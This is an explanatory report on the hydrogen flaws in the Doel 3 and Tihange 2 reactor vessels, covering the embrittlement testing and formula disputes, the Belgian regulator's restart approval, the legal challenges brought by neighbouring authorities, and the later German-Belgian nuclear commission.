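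Scott, whom Bogaerts had recommended, estimated that the hydrogen in the water corresponded to a pressure of about 0.35 atmospheres at 300°C and 2 atmospheres at room temperature. He thought Electrabel was wrong to treat the sources of hydrogen separately, but that neither radiation splitting the water nor nuclear reactions in the steel would add much hydrogen. Electrabel had tested a pressure of 100 bar, roughly fifty times his higher figure.

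Peter Andresen of General Electric reached a similar conclusion. He noted that the cladding makes up only about 3 percent of the wall's thickness but is about 200 times less permeable to hydrogen than the steel behind it. On those figures, the cladding would provide roughly six-sevenths of the wall's resistance to hydrogen.

On 6 November, two weeks after Electrabel's answers, FANC concluded that it had ruled out hydrogen as a cause of growth. Bel V more cautiously called such growth "unlikely", and the professors' group had excluded it only at operating temperature. Electrabel's later calculations covered most of what this left open, but FANC and Bel V evaluated those calculations themselves. The argument from balance is the strongest evidence in FANC's favour because it does not depend on the details of Electrabel's model.

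Electrabel also cited measurements that found no significant hydrogen in flakes. The measurements were made on VB395, which had never held reactor water, so they provide little evidence about hydrogen that a vessel absorbs in service.

### What the two professors still disputed

Bogaerts and Macdonald held to their hypothesis after the hearings. In an August 2015 paper with two co-authors, quoted in FANC's note, they wrote that it remained unclear whether the flaws were only manufacturing faults or were still growing. They considered it certain that significant amounts of hydrogen would enter the wall during operation, but wrote that the flow "might be large or small" and gave no evidence that any flake had grown. They left open whether closure would be necessary, and wanted frequent scans if the reactors restarted.

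The disagreement was mainly about how much hydrogen reaches the flakes. If corrosion or radiation could drive far more hydrogen into the steel than the dissolved gas alone would supply, the pressure could exceed Scott's estimate. Measuring how much hydrogen passes through clad vessel steel, under radiation and in water like the reactor's, could have tested this directly. Opening flakes from the vessels would have shown how much gas they held, but it would have destroyed the vessels.

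Repeated scans could test whether the flakes were growing without settling what would cause the growth. Operators cool the vessel for every refuelling outage, so each scan would follow at least one normal cooldown, when the professors' group thought the pressure in the flakes might rise. If the flakes stayed the same size over several full cycles, that would be evidence against growth by either hydrogen or fatigue. It would not show how the flakes would behave in an emergency cooldown.

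## Whether the flawed steel became brittle faster than predicted

Whether a flake starts to grow depends on its size and the steel around it. Electrabel argued that the unexpectedly brittle samples of March 2014 came from an abnormal forging. When FANC approved the second restart, nobody knew why the forging had behaved that way, so Electrabel relied on comparisons with other steels.

### How engineers predict brittleness

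Laboratories find the temperature at which a steel turns brittle by breaking small notched bars of it with a swinging hammer at different temperatures. A tough bar absorbs much more energy than a brittle one. The transition temperature is the temperature at which the bars absorb a set amount of energy, 41 joules in the Belgian tests.

Irradiated bars must be warmer to absorb the same energy. Engineers call this rise in the transition temperature the shift, and add it to the reference temperature that the steel had when it was new. FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue* (2015), the final report of the board that reviewed the embrittlement formulas, gives the usual calculation:

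reference temperature in service = starting value + shift + margin

The starting value comes from tests on steel cut from one end of each ring during manufacture. The margin covers uncertainty in the other two terms.

Operators estimate the shift with a trend formula fitted to samples from many reactors. The French formula that Electrabel adopted after 2014, called RSE-M after the code that contains it, is

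shift = chemistry factor × dose^0.59

The chemistry factor rises with the steel's copper, phosphorus and nickel content. The dose is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of steel. Forty years of operation would bring it to about 6 × 10¹⁹ in the most exposed part of the wall. Because the exponent is below one, doubling the dose increases the shift by about half.

In 2012 Electrabel used an older French formula and added a flat 50°C for the flaked steel. According to Bel V, Electrabel allowed 11°C because the enriched zones might be less tough from the start and 14°C because the steel at a flake's edge might be less tough than the steel between flakes. It took both figures from tests on unirradiated VB395. Another 17°C covered the extra copper, phosphorus and nickel in the enriched zones, which would make them more sensitive to radiation. The remaining 8°C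 was a reserve.

### Why the tests needed a stand-in

Electrabel still had a piece of steel that the makers had cut out of the Doel 3 ring above the core shells to make an opening for a pipe, and spare steel from the upper end of the Doel 3 upper core shell. It also had results from each vessel's routine embrittlement samples. None of this steel contained flakes.

According to FANC, VB395 was the only flaked material available at the time, and its chemistry was similar to that of the vessels.

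Electrabel irradiated the samples in BR2, a research reactor at the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK•CEN, in a loop that imitates the conditions in a pressurised-water reactor. A run of about a month could give the steel the dose that the vessels would receive in forty years.

### Four runs in the test reactor

The first run took place in February 2014. When the laboratory broke the VB395 samples in March, their toughness had fallen much further than Electrabel's formula allowed. Electrabel's internal safety reviewers then spent two days at the laboratory checking the sample preparation, tool calibration, dose measurement and tests. They found nothing that could explain the result, according to SCP's *Tihange 2 Reactor Pressure Vessel Assessment* (2015).

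A second run in April and May confirmed the result. In one comparison Bel V gives from the two runs, at a dose of about 6.5 × 10¹⁹, the transition temperature of the steel between the flakes had risen about 50°C more than one of the older French formulas predicted. That prediction already used the chemistry measured in the enriched zone, so the 17°C that Electrabel had set aside for chemistry could not cover the excess. That left only the 8°C reserve and the ordinary allowance for scatter.

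The excess looks larger when compared with the newer formula. In another test, at about 7 × 10¹⁹, the total shift was 120°C, while the formula predicted roughly 40°C.

The second run also included the two unflaked steels from Doel 3. Both behaved as predicted, so the test reactor did not make every steel unusually brittle.

In July and August 2014 Electrabel irradiated samples at lower doses. VB395 became less abnormal as the dose fell. Bel V compared the results with data from French reactors and found that they were not unusual below about 4 × 10¹⁹. The vessel wall absorbs neutrons, so the dose falls steeply with depth, and many flakes several centimetres inside the wall would never receive the dose at which VB395 behaved worst. The flakes just beneath the cladding, however, receive the highest dose and also come under the most tension during sudden cooling.

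The fourth run, in February 2015, tested KS02, a German forging for a reactor vessel flange. Its manufacturer had rejected it in 1971, and German researchers had studied it in the following decades. In 2012 Electrabel had described KS02's flaws as cavities that formed when the steel solidified and were then stretched by forging. After the unexpected results of 2014, Electrabel searched the archives, examined leftover pieces and concluded that the flaws were hydrogen flakes. Bel V and FANC accepted this conclusion.

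KS02 became brittle as predicted, both in the flaked zone and outside it. The reclassification was convenient for Electrabel, but the new results agreed with German irradiation tests made long before anyone found flaws in the Belgian vessels. This agreement helped remove the review board's worry that the very fast irradiation in BR2 might distort the results.

SCP summarised how each steel behaved. The last column shows whether radiation lowered the stress at which the steel splits suddenly:

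| Steel | Flakes in the samples | Rise in transition temperature | Splitting stress after irradiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VB395, flaked zone | Yes | Above prediction | Fell |
| VB395, next to the flaked zone | No | As predicted in hammer tests, above prediction in toughness tests | Fell |
| VB395, far from the flakes | No | As predicted | Fell |
| KS02 | Both kinds | As predicted | Did not fall |
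| Doel 3 pipe-opening piece | No | As predicted | Did not fall |
| Doel 3 upper core shell | No | As predicted | Did not fall |
| Tihange 2 upper core shell | No | As predicted | Did not fall according to SCP, no data according to Bel V |

### The argument that VB395 was an outlier

Electrabel had to show that the flakes had not caused the extra brittleness, and that the vessels were unlikely to share whatever had.

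Some of the VB395 samples used a real flake as the starting crack, and others had an artificial crack in the steel between flakes. After irradiation, both types were about equally brittle. FANC had written in 2013 that flaking made steel somewhat more brittle, but it now concluded from these results that flakes had no direct effect on fracture toughness. An engineer could treat a flake like any other crack. KS02 supported this conclusion, since it was full of flakes and showed no extra brittleness.

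VB395 also became brittle in an unusual way. Radiation normally makes steel brittle by hardening it. VB395 hardened by the expected amount, but the stress needed to split it also fell. Heating irradiated steel to 450°C for 150 hours should undo the damage from hardening. In VB395 this treatment fully restored the strength properties but reversed only 41°C of the 120°C shift, about the amount that the newer formula attributed to hardening. An hour at 610°C reversed about 80 percent of the shift. Bel V agreed that a second process besides hardening was probably involved.

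The manufacturing history of VB395 suggested some possible explanations. The review board noted that the ladle had previously held stainless steel, which left extra chromium in the forging, and that the heat treatment was unusual. The steel was also unusually strong before irradiation. Electrabel's experts were left with two possible causes: impurities collecting at the boundaries of tiny particles in the steel, or a weakening of the hard, brittle constituent known as martensite. They expected neither in the vessels, because nobody had reported similar manufacturing problems with them.

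Most of the board's members were persuaded. They knew of no other forging in which one part had become so much more brittle than another, and they judged VB395 "anomalous and unrepresentative".

### Weak points in the argument

Bel V thought that the vessels probably did not share the problem, but wrote that this view lacked "a sound and well-reasoned demonstration". Before irradiation, an engineer could not have predicted from the chemistry, grain structure or manufacturing history of the two flaked forgings that VB395 would turn brittle and KS02 would not.

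The vessels could be compared with only two flaked steels, which had given opposite results. VB395 was the closer match. Bel V placed it in the same family of steels as the vessels, whereas KS02 contained 1.29 percent nickel, well above the 0.7 percent limit of the newer formula. KS02 was also a much thicker forging, about 77 cm against 20 cm. Its normal behaviour shows that a steel can have flakes without becoming unusually brittle, but is weaker evidence about which of the two steels the vessels resembled.

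Bel V also found the comparison between real flakes and artificial cracks "poorly convincing" as evidence about the cause. It shows that the flakes did not make the steel around them more brittle, but the conditions that produce flakes might also make steel sensitive to radiation. In VB395 the flakes had formed in streaks that were mostly martensite, the constituent that Electrabel suspected. Excluding such a link would require a steel that became abnormally brittle in the same way without containing flakes, and Bel V knew of no clear case. The flake-free end of VB395 came closest because its splitting stress fell, although its transition temperature rose only as predicted.

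The tests of steel from the vessels did not cover the two rings with the most flakes, the Doel 3 lower core shell and the Tihange 2 upper core shell. In Bel V's view, normal results from the Doel 3 upper core shell and pipe-opening piece did not show that these two rings were free of the problem. The lack of reported manufacturing problems was also weak reassurance, because some of the Rotterdam yard's papers are missing and its final inspection records do not mention the flaws.

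SCP, which is part of Electrabel, reached a similar position. It wrote that applying the VB395 results to the vessels rested on "strong engineering judgment" and that, without knowing the cause, nobody could formally demonstrate that the results applied.

Electrabel's laboratories had examined the microstructure of VB395 with optical and scanning electron microscopes, which cannot resolve the nanometre-scale damage that radiation does to steel. The board recommended further research using transmission electron microscopy and atom probe tomography, which maps individual atoms, but did not make it a condition of the restart. According to FANC, Oak Ridge National Laboratory also recommended further work on the cause.

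### Adding VB395's behaviour to the formula

Electrabel could not prove that the vessels differed from VB395, so it assumed for the calculation that they did not. It subtracted the shift that RSE-M predicted for the flaked zone of VB395 from the measured shift, then added the difference, adjusted for dose, to the predicted shift of every core shell.

This was a reasonable way to deal with an unexplained result, though it assumes the vessels are no worse than VB395. SCP saw no technical reason to think they were worse, but the assumption treats the worst of a very small number of forgings as the limit.

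Bel V and the board's majority interpreted the extra term differently, which led them to different conclusions about the toughness of the steel when it was new. The majority thought the term was probably unnecessary, and therefore counted it as spare safety margin that could make up for a possible shortfall elsewhere. Bel V called it a "safety provision", needed because nobody knew how the flaked steel in the vessels behaved under radiation, and so did not accept that it could also cover another shortfall.

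### The ninth member of the board

The board of nine experts first met from 3 to 7 November 2014. Electrabel had proposed a first version of its formula, but KS02 had not yet been irradiated in the test reactor. Shortly before the meeting, Electrabel produced evidence that the odd behaviour of VB395 extended beyond its enriched zones. The board decided that the case was not mature enough for a firm judgement, and FANC and its technical advisers agreed. In December, FANC asked for more work.

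At the second meeting, from 22 to 24 April 2015, eight of the nine members had no major concerns about the method, but one did. The board had defined a major concern as one that Electrabel had to resolve through further work before the method could be acceptable, and a minor concern as one where more work would help but was not essential.

All nine members noticed that Electrabel took the starting value for each ring from steel at one end, where enrichment is usually weaker than it is around the flakes. If the enriched steel was less tough from the beginning, the calculation started too low. The majority called this a minor concern, because the extra VB395 term probably made up for it and the calculated margins were large. The ninth member thought the dense flakes near the inner surface of the Doel 3 lower core shell might be a sign of stronger enrichment than tests on other steel had covered.

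KS02 showed that the concern was realistic, because before irradiation its enriched zone had a transition temperature 47°C higher than the rest of the forging. The majority replied that KS02 was a different steel and a much larger forging, and Bel V agreed that the sampling location had probably exaggerated the difference. In the Doel 3 pipe-opening piece, the same difference was only 6°C.

Electrabel's estimates also counted against the ninth member's premise, because they put the least enrichment in the Doel 3 lower core shell, the ring with the most flakes. But Electrabel had calculated them from the steel's chemistry and could not measure enrichment in the vessel. The link between flakes and enrichment was therefore doubtful, though nobody had ruled it out for that ring.

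In late May FANC partly sided with the ninth member and told Electrabel that the formula was not yet acceptable. Bel V wanted each term in the formula to be cautious enough by itself, so it rejected Electrabel's argument that caution elsewhere in the analysis covered the difference. Electrabel submitted a revised formula at the end of June, and FANC accepted it.

One expert's dissent therefore had an effect that it would not have had under a simple majority vote. But it was not the only reason for the change, because FANC and Bel V had been reviewing the formula in parallel. The board's final report in August kept its April conclusions, including the minority concern.

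### What the changes did to the result

The revised formula is

reference temperature = starting value + 10°C for enrichment + RSE-M shift + VB395 term + margin

Bel V had estimated that enrichment raised the starting value by 0 to 20°C, and considered 10°C an acceptable middle figure, with a standard deviation of 5°C.

Electrabel made two other changes at the same time, and both lowered the result. First, it removed the uncertainty attached to the VB395 term. Bel V supported this because three differently affected parts of a single forging could not yield a meaningful average or spread, and it preferred to treat the value from the flaked zone, the worst of the three, as an upper limit. Second, Electrabel followed the French code and assumed less extra copper, phosphorus and nickel in the enriched zones than it had in 2012. Bel V did not object to this change.

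The margin is twice the combined standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual ones. The original formula had a margin of 36.2°C. The standard deviations that remained were 8.3°C for the starting value, 5°C for enrichment and 9.3°C for the RSE-M shift, which give

2 × √(8.3² + 5² + 9.3²) ≈ 27°C

The smaller margin cancelled about 9°C of the 10°C that Electrabel had added, and the lower chemistry allowance more than offset the rest. FANC's intervention produced a formula with a better justification for each term, but Bel V reports that the original formula gave results at least as severe for every core shell.

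Electrabel had used the original, more severe formula in its calculations for individual flakes, so it did not need to repeat them. However, it used the milder revised formula for the American limit on sudden cooling, which produced the narrow margins of 16 or 17°C.

### How much room was left

The margin was much larger for individual flakes. It exceeded 80°C for the 11 whose safety depended on the steel's brittleness, and Oak Ridge agreed with this result. SCP counted two such flakes at Tihange 2, with a smallest margin of 110°C, which would leave nine at Doel 3.

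The 80°C margin remains after the VB395 term is included. The vessel steel would use it up only if it were as sensitive to radiation as VB395 and had a further 80°C of brittleness from some other source. The review board considered a case in which the vessels had both the extra shift of VB395 and the large starting difference seen in KS02. About 30°C of the margin would then remain.

These margins explain why the board accepted the argument even though it left a central cause unknown. The board wrote that a large margin can justify relying partly on expert judgement instead of direct experimental evidence. But the margins came from Electrabel's figures for the size of the flakes and the load on them, which the board had to take as given.

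SCP's review confirms Tweer and Renneberg's objection that the 2015 formulas predicted less embrittlement than the 2012 formula. This was true for most of the flakes, because VB395 became unusually brittle only at high doses. To test the effect, Electrabel repeated the calculation with a KS02-based curve close to the 2012 one, and the margins hardly changed.

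## Who had the right to decide: national authority, treaties and courts

Belgium did not need the consent of Germany, the Netherlands or Luxembourg to restart the reactors, because no treaty gave them a vote. It had to consult them only about new or changed projects, and a restart after a safety shutdown probably does not count as one. Public bodies from the three countries therefore turned to the Belgian courts. They lost one case because the court ruled that they had sued too late, and the other on its merits.

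### National responsibility and peer review

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl accident, leaves authority with the country that has the plant. Its preamble reaffirms that "responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". Members must have a regulator and place the main responsibility for safety on the licence holder. They must also improve older plants where necessary and plan to close those they cannot improve enough. Each government judges for itself whether a plant can be improved enough.

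Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a country planning a new nuclear plant must consult nearby members that the plant could affect and give them the information they need to assess the risk to their own territory. Doel 3 and Tihange 2 had passed that stage decades earlier. For plants already running, members write reports on their own safety and question one another at meetings held at least every three years. A government can embarrass another at these meetings but cannot overrule it. If two members disagree about what the convention requires, it provides only for more consultation.

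The Euratom safety directive of 2009 made much the same principles EU law. Each member state must have a regulator independent of anyone promoting nuclear power, and must invite foreign experts at least every ten years to review that regulator and the national rules. Such a review covers the system as a whole, so it would not have reopened FANC's decision on two particular vessels. A 2014 amendment added joint reviews of a chosen technical topic and required regulators to cooperate with their counterparts in neighbouring countries. Member states had until August 2017, almost two years after the second restart, to put the amendment into national law.

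Germany could in theory have taken Belgium to the EU Court of Justice, but it would have had to name a duty that Belgium had broken. The RSK doubted that Electrabel's proof was good enough, but the directive left that judgement to the Belgian regulator. In 2017 the German environment ministry told the Dutch that it saw no legal basis for demanding a shutdown.

### When a country must consult its neighbours

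The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country to assess the environmental effects of certain activities, including nuclear power stations, before authorising them, and to let affected countries and their residents comment. It covers "any activity or any major change to an activity" that needs an official decision. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment contains a similar duty for projects, which it defines mainly as "the execution of construction works or of other installations or schemes". Under both, the country must take the comments into account but may go ahead even if its neighbours object.

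In 2019 the EU Court applied these rules to two other Belgian reactors, Doel 1 and Doel 2. Under the phase-out law, Doel 1 had to stop producing electricity on 15 February 2015. That June the Belgian parliament passed a law that let it restart and run until February 2025, and moved Doel 2's closing date to December 2025. In return the owner would pay the state an annual fee. Two Belgian environmental groups, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law because nobody had first assessed its environmental effects or consulted the public. The Constitutional Court sent the EU Court nine questions in 2017. *Entscheid Nr. 34/2020* (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2020), the German text of its later judgment, sets them out in full.

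The EU Court ruled on 29 July 2019 that Belgium should have done an assessment. According to World Nuclear News' *EU court rules on extended operation of Doel units*, Electrabel was spending €700 million on modernising the two reactors, and the judges found the works "such as to affect the physical reality of the sites concerned". The law did not mention the works, which appeared only in a later agreement between the state and Electrabel, but the judges treated the law and the works as closely connected. Otherwise a government could avoid an assessment by putting the extension in one document and the works in another. Because Doel is so close to the border, Belgium also had to consult the Netherlands.

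Both reactors nevertheless kept running. The EU Court allowed the Belgian judges to keep the law in force if ending it would create a real and serious danger of power cuts, but only for as long as Belgium needed to correct the mistake. Nuclear plants produced 38 percent of the country's electricity in 2018. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the law but preserved its effects until parliament passed a properly assessed replacement, or the end of 2022 at the latest. By the time of that ruling, the reactors had been running under the unlawful extension for more than four years.

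The ruling led Belgium's economy ministry to commission a 415-page environmental assessment, SCK CEN's *Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung* (2023), before the country extended the lives of Doel 4 and Tihange 3. The Austrian state of Salzburg, whose capital is more than 600 km from Tihange, put the German version on its website. Aachen, a tenth as far away, had received no such document before Tihange 2 restarted.

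### Why a restart probably does not count

The EU Court required an environmental assessment for Doel 1, which was also restarting after a halt, because of the ten extra years of operation and the building work. It did not hold that a restart alone was enough. The 2015 restart of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 involved neither an extension nor building work. Their closing dates stayed where parliament had set them in 2003, and Electrabel's precautions, such as slower heating and cooling, warmer emergency water at Doel 3 and repeated scans, hardly altered the sites. In a 2011 case about Brussels Airport, the EU Court had already held that renewing an operating permit without physical works is not a project. On that test, FANC could approve the restart without an environmental assessment.

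The neighbours would have had a better argument under the Espoo Convention, because a "major change" to an activity need not involve construction. They could have said that the original licence assumed a sound reactor vessel, and that running one with thousands of flakes was a different activity. Belgium could have answered that the plant was doing what it had done since the 1980s, with the same steel. No court has settled this question. Aachen did not rely on Espoo or the EU's assessment rules in any of the four grounds of its annulment action.

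If this reading is right, the law oddly required Belgium to consult the Netherlands about works meant to make two old reactors safer, but not about restarting two others after finding that their vessels fell short of the required quality. Construction is a convenient trigger for consultation because it is easy to define, but the restarts followed new knowledge about plants that had barely changed.

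### Aachen's annulment action

On 5 February 2016 the Aachen region sued the Belgian state and FANC, asking the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, to annul FANC's approval for Tihange 2. The environment ministries in Berlin and Düsseldorf had assumed that German plaintiffs would not win in Belgium, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Tihange 2 in Belgium* (2016), a notice from the region's German law firm, Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek. Electrabel and North Rhine-Westphalia intervened in the case, and Rhineland-Palatinate applied to join in August.

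Plaintiffs at the Council of State must have a personal and direct interest in the case. StädteRegion Aachen based its interest on its legal duties, which include running about thirty nurseries and twenty schools and preparing for disasters. In its suit, the region came closest to claiming a say for people abroad when it argued that an annulment would shut the reactor, and that any new decision could then follow consultation with everyone directly affected, including the region.

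Rhineland-Palatinate added an interest in property, as it owns forest and pasture around the town of Prüm. Its border is about 75 km from Tihange 2. In its application to join, the *Beitrittsantragschrift*, the state used official German guidance to calculate that after an accident the caesium in the air 250 km away could reach 100 times the level at which food is likely to breach EU limits. The state would then be unable to sell its game and livestock. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had caused such losses, and Germany still had to destroy about 1,200 tonnes of wild boar meat between 1995 and 2015. Courts are used to property claims, so this was a sensible way to present a risk from abroad.

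Aachen put forward four grounds for annulment. The simplest was that FANC had published its evaluation and the expert reports only in English, apart from summaries, although Belgian law requires central authorities to address the public in Dutch and French.

The second ground mattered most to the question of who may decide. Under a Belgian law of 15 April 1994, only the King, in practice the federal government acting by royal decree, may license the riskiest nuclear plants or change, suspend or withdraw their licences. He may not delegate this power. FANC checks that operators comply with the licence. Aachen argued that the flaws were so serious that the original licence no longer showed the plant to be in order, and that the government therefore had to confirm it again before any restart. The 1994 law does not define a licence, so the region used the Euratom directive's definition, which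 includes any legal document that confers responsibility for operating a nuclear plant.

The government's statements supported the region. In August 2012 it announced that FANC would decide first, followed by the interior minister and the government, and in November the minister told parliament the same. When FANC approved the first restart in May 2013, the government only took note of it. But Aachen's own account of the 1994 debates shows that parliament did not want to involve the King in every simple finding that a plant met its conditions. FANC could say that it had made such a finding, though this one was hardly simple, since it took almost 20 months and six groups of reviewers.

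Aachen also challenged a royal decree of November 2011 on nuclear safety, which allows the regulator to approve changes to a plant's operating limits. Aachen argued that the decree conflicted with the 1994 law and that a caretaker government had no power to issue it. If the judges had agreed, they would have cast doubt on rules that applied to every Belgian reactor.

The third ground was that FANC had been careless. The region said that the agency had made up its procedure as it went along and then not followed it. Jan Bens, FANC's director general, had told members of parliament in 2015 that the agency approved Electrabel's method after its international experts gave their conclusions orally, before they had finished their report. Jean-Marc Nollet, a Green member, said this was impossible. AIB-Vinçotte's reports are dated 16 November, four days after FANC's final evaluation. Bens explained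 that FANC had received all the conclusions by the 12th and took its decision only on the 17th, after its Scientific Council had met.

Aachen also relied on Belgian case law under which an authority must have sufficiently certain facts when it decides and may not postpone part of its assessment. FANC had called hydrogen flaking the "most likely" origin of the flaws, attributed the brittleness of VB395 to "an unknown phenomenon" and ordered later scans to check for growth. But a regulator can be unsure of a cause and still have good evidence that the margin is large enough. The argument about growth was stronger, since FANC admitted that the reactors had run too briefly to prove that the flakes were stable.

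The fourth ground combined the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights with the precautionary principle in EU law. It also invoked a Belgian constitutional rule that authorities may not significantly lower the protection of health and the environment without a reason of public interest. Aachen said the difference between a reactor being off and running was black and white. Taken literally, this would stop any reactor from restarting after an outage. The precautionary argument was better, because FANC had described the 2014 shutdown as a precaution after the VB395 results and nobody had since explained those results.

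The Council of State did not rule on any of this because Aachen sued too late. Belgian law allows 60 days to file such an action. Aachen counted from 7 December 2015, when the political groups in its assembly tabled a resolution against the restart, and by that count it filed on the last day. But FANC had announced the approval on 17 November, 80 days before the suit.

The region fairly complained that FANC had published only the announcement and the reports on its website, not the decision itself. Aachen could not find the formal decisions on the halts or on either restart. Even Electrabel (2016), in its brief to the court, wrote that it had suspended operation itself and that "it was decided" to keep the reactors off until it had proved them safe, without identifying who decided. But the resolution of 7 December said that FANC had given its permission "a few days ago", so the assembly's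 members already knew this.

According to StädteRegion Aachen's *Sachstand „Dreiländer-Region gegen Tihange“* (2018), the judges at the November 2018 hearing discussed only when the region should have known about the decision. They pointed to Electrabel statements reported in the media in November 2015 and dismissed the action as out of time. Helmut Etschenberg, the head of the region, thought the time limit should have run only from 10 December, when the assembly voted to act. That reading would let a public body choose its own starting date. The region's lawyers saw no hope in an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Belgium's supreme court. After almost three years, nobody had ruled on whether FANC or the government should have approved the restart.

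### The civil suit

By then the region had a second case under way, having sued the Belgian state, FANC and Electrabel in the Brussels Court of First Instance in December 2016. The Dutch city of Maastricht, the Luxembourg town of Wiltz, two companies and nine individuals joined it as plaintiffs. The individuals included the leaders of the political groups in Aachen's assembly. Some press reports, such as Reuters' *Belgium does not have to Shut Engie Nuclear Reactor, Court Rules* (2020), also listed states as plaintiffs, perhaps because two German states had taken part in the first case.

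The plaintiffs wanted Tihange 2 shut down at least until all doubts about its safety were settled. Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek's *City Region Aachen and its partners file second lawsuit against Tihange* (2016) explains that the first case contested formal aspects of the restart permit, whereas the second concerned whether the Belgian authorities had done everything they could to protect people from a nuclear accident, and whether FANC had investigated enough. Germany had similarly asked for a temporary halt, but a halt until "all" doubts were settled might never have ended.

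The plaintiffs argued that inspectors could have found the flaws when the vessel was made, that the yard should never have used the steel, and that nobody yet knew whether the flaws dated from manufacture or had formed in service. In 2018 they added evidence that inspectors had found decaying concrete in the safety bunkers of several Belgian reactors, and misplaced steel reinforcement in some of them. Aachen said these findings cast doubt on whether the bunkers could withstand a plane crash. Etschenberg accepted that the new material would delay the case.

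The court ruled on 3 September 2020. It found the claim "admissible but unfounded", Leo Tubbax, spokesman for the Belgian campaign group Stop Nuclear Energy, told The Brussels Times. Foreign public bodies could therefore have a Belgian judge examine FANC's conduct, which the ministries in Berlin and Düsseldorf had not disputed, but they did not persuade the judge that FANC had done wrong.

World Nuclear News' *Court backs Tihange 2 restart decision* reports that the judge found FANC had acted carefully. The agency had taken immediate measures, demanded a temporary shutdown, made Electrabel justify a restart and studied the problem in depth with many international experts. The plaintiffs could not prove that FANC had deliberately withheld documents, and the judge saw no evidence that it had put economic or other interests above people's safety. The judge also found that FANC had informed the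 public sufficiently through press releases, reports and advice.

Two of these findings are more favourable to FANC than the record supports. The agency refused to let the reactors restart without proof, but it had not ordered either of them to stop. As for informing the public, Aachen had complained in its first suit that FANC published the documents from the whole review on 17 November 2015, the day it announced the restart. The public could then read the reports, but it was too late to comment on them.

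The ruling also did not settle whether FANC had judged the vessel correctly. The judge asked whether the agency had behaved carefully and honestly, and a regulator can do both and still be wrong. Tubbax complained that the court had simply followed FANC on the substance and "does not doubt for a second the safety of this reactor". But it is hard to see what else a judge could have done. The RSK, which had far more expertise, had needed more than two years to resolve most of its own doubts, and its 2018 assessment was public by 2020.

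Neither Tubbax nor the region's lawyers announced an appeal. Tubbax saw no need for one, because the reactor was due to close in February 2023 and a higher court would probably hear the case only around then. The lawyers, Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek, wrote in *Tihange 2 nuclear power plant* (2020) that the plaintiffs would first analyse the detailed grounds of the judgment.

### One accountable regulator or a say for those at risk

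The courts left the decision with Belgium, and there are good reasons for that. FANC could see every document, send inspectors into the plants and order Electrabel to do more work, and no foreign body could do any of these things. The German ministry had acknowledged in 2016 that only FANC had all the documents. Having one regulator in charge also makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake. If three or four governments had to agree, each could blame the others, and an operator might face contradictory demands.

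A foreign veto would also have let anti-nuclear neighbours influence Belgian energy policy. They could have called any objection a safety concern, and Belgians would have paid to replace the electricity.

The argument for giving neighbouring countries a say is that people in Aachen and Maastricht carried part of the risk and had no vote. When FANC approved a method on the basis of an oral report, Nollet could confront Bens in the Belgian parliament, but a councillor from Aachen could not. The region also could not be sure of hearing about an accident in time. In January 2016 its emergency planners were still checking which channels would alert them to a serious incident at Tihange.

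The elected government also weakened Belgium's argument from accountability by leaving the final decision to FANC, after promising in 2012 to take it itself. FANC had full access to the evidence, but it could share that evidence with others. When FANC and Electrabel gave the Germans more calculations in 2018, the RSK dropped most of its objections. FANC's access to the documents is a good reason for it to make the decision, but it doesn't justify making other experts wait until after the restart to see them.

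Germany did have authority over the fuel it exported to Tihange 2. A plant at Lingen in north-western Germany made fuel rods for the reactor, and a German federal office licensed their export on behalf of the environment ministry. In July 2018 Aachen's assembly voted unanimously to examine a lawsuit against those licences. Blocking the exports would have let the reactor's opponents use national authority too, since Germany would have been deciding alone on a matter that affected Belgium's electricity.

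Most of the argument concerns a veto, which the Espoo Convention does not give neighbouring states even for a new reactor. A right to see the evidence and ask questions before a restart would have answered much of the complaint about representation while leaving the decision with FANC. It would have caused little delay in 2014 and 2015, when both reactors were off for 21 months anyway. Instead, the German experts asked their questions after FANC had approved the restart and got some of the answers while the reactors were running.

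## What the neighbours' pressure changed and what became of the reactors

Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg got regular meetings, more information and better preparation for an accident, but they never got Belgium to stop either reactor. Electrabel closed Doel 3 in September 2022 and Tihange 2 at the end of January 2023, as the phase-out law of 2003 required. Belgium repealed that law in 2025, and its government is now negotiating to buy all seven reactors, but Doel 3 and Tihange 2 will probably never run again.

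### The agreement between Germany and Belgium

The plan for a joint nuclear commission predated Germany's request for a halt. In 2012 the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, Hannelore Kraft, and the Belgian prime minister, Elio Di Rupo, agreed to work towards one, according to a report to the state's parliament, the Landtag NRW. Several rounds of talks followed, but the two countries negotiated a formal agreement only after Hendricks met Jambon on 1 February 2016. The German Environment Ministry announced the plan that day in *Berlin and Brussels aim to intensify cooperation on nuclear safety* (2016).

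Hendricks and Jambon signed the agreement on 19 December 2016 after about ten months of negotiation, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Germany and Belgium want to improve exchange of information on nuclear power* (2016). The agreement covers the exchange of information and experience, and cooperation on nuclear safety, radiation protection, spent fuel and radioactive waste. The two countries set up a commission to meet at least once a year and agreed to visit each other's nuclear plants, the energy news service Clean Energy Wire reported.

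The commission first met for two days in June 2017. FANC attended for Belgium, and the German environment ministry attended with officials from North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate, according to the German Environment Ministry's *First meeting of the German-Belgian Nuclear Commission*. They agreed on how to work together and communicate. The Germans also reminded the Belgians of Hendricks's request "to shut down the reactors", as Clean Energy Wire's *First meeting of German-Belgian nuclear commission* quotes the ministry's press release. Hendricks had asked only for a temporary halt, and loose wording like this may help explain why Dutch members of parliament believed that Germany wanted closure.

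At the second meeting, in Brussels on 13 and 14 June 2018, the talks "focused again" on the flaws in the two vessels, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Second meeting of the German-Belgian Nuclear Commission* (2018). The members also reviewed their working arrangements and planned a third meeting for the summer of 2019. By the June meeting, the RSK had dropped most of its objections, after an exchange with FANC that had begun almost a year before the agreement. So the agreement made existing contacts permanent, and the German experts might well have got their answers without it.

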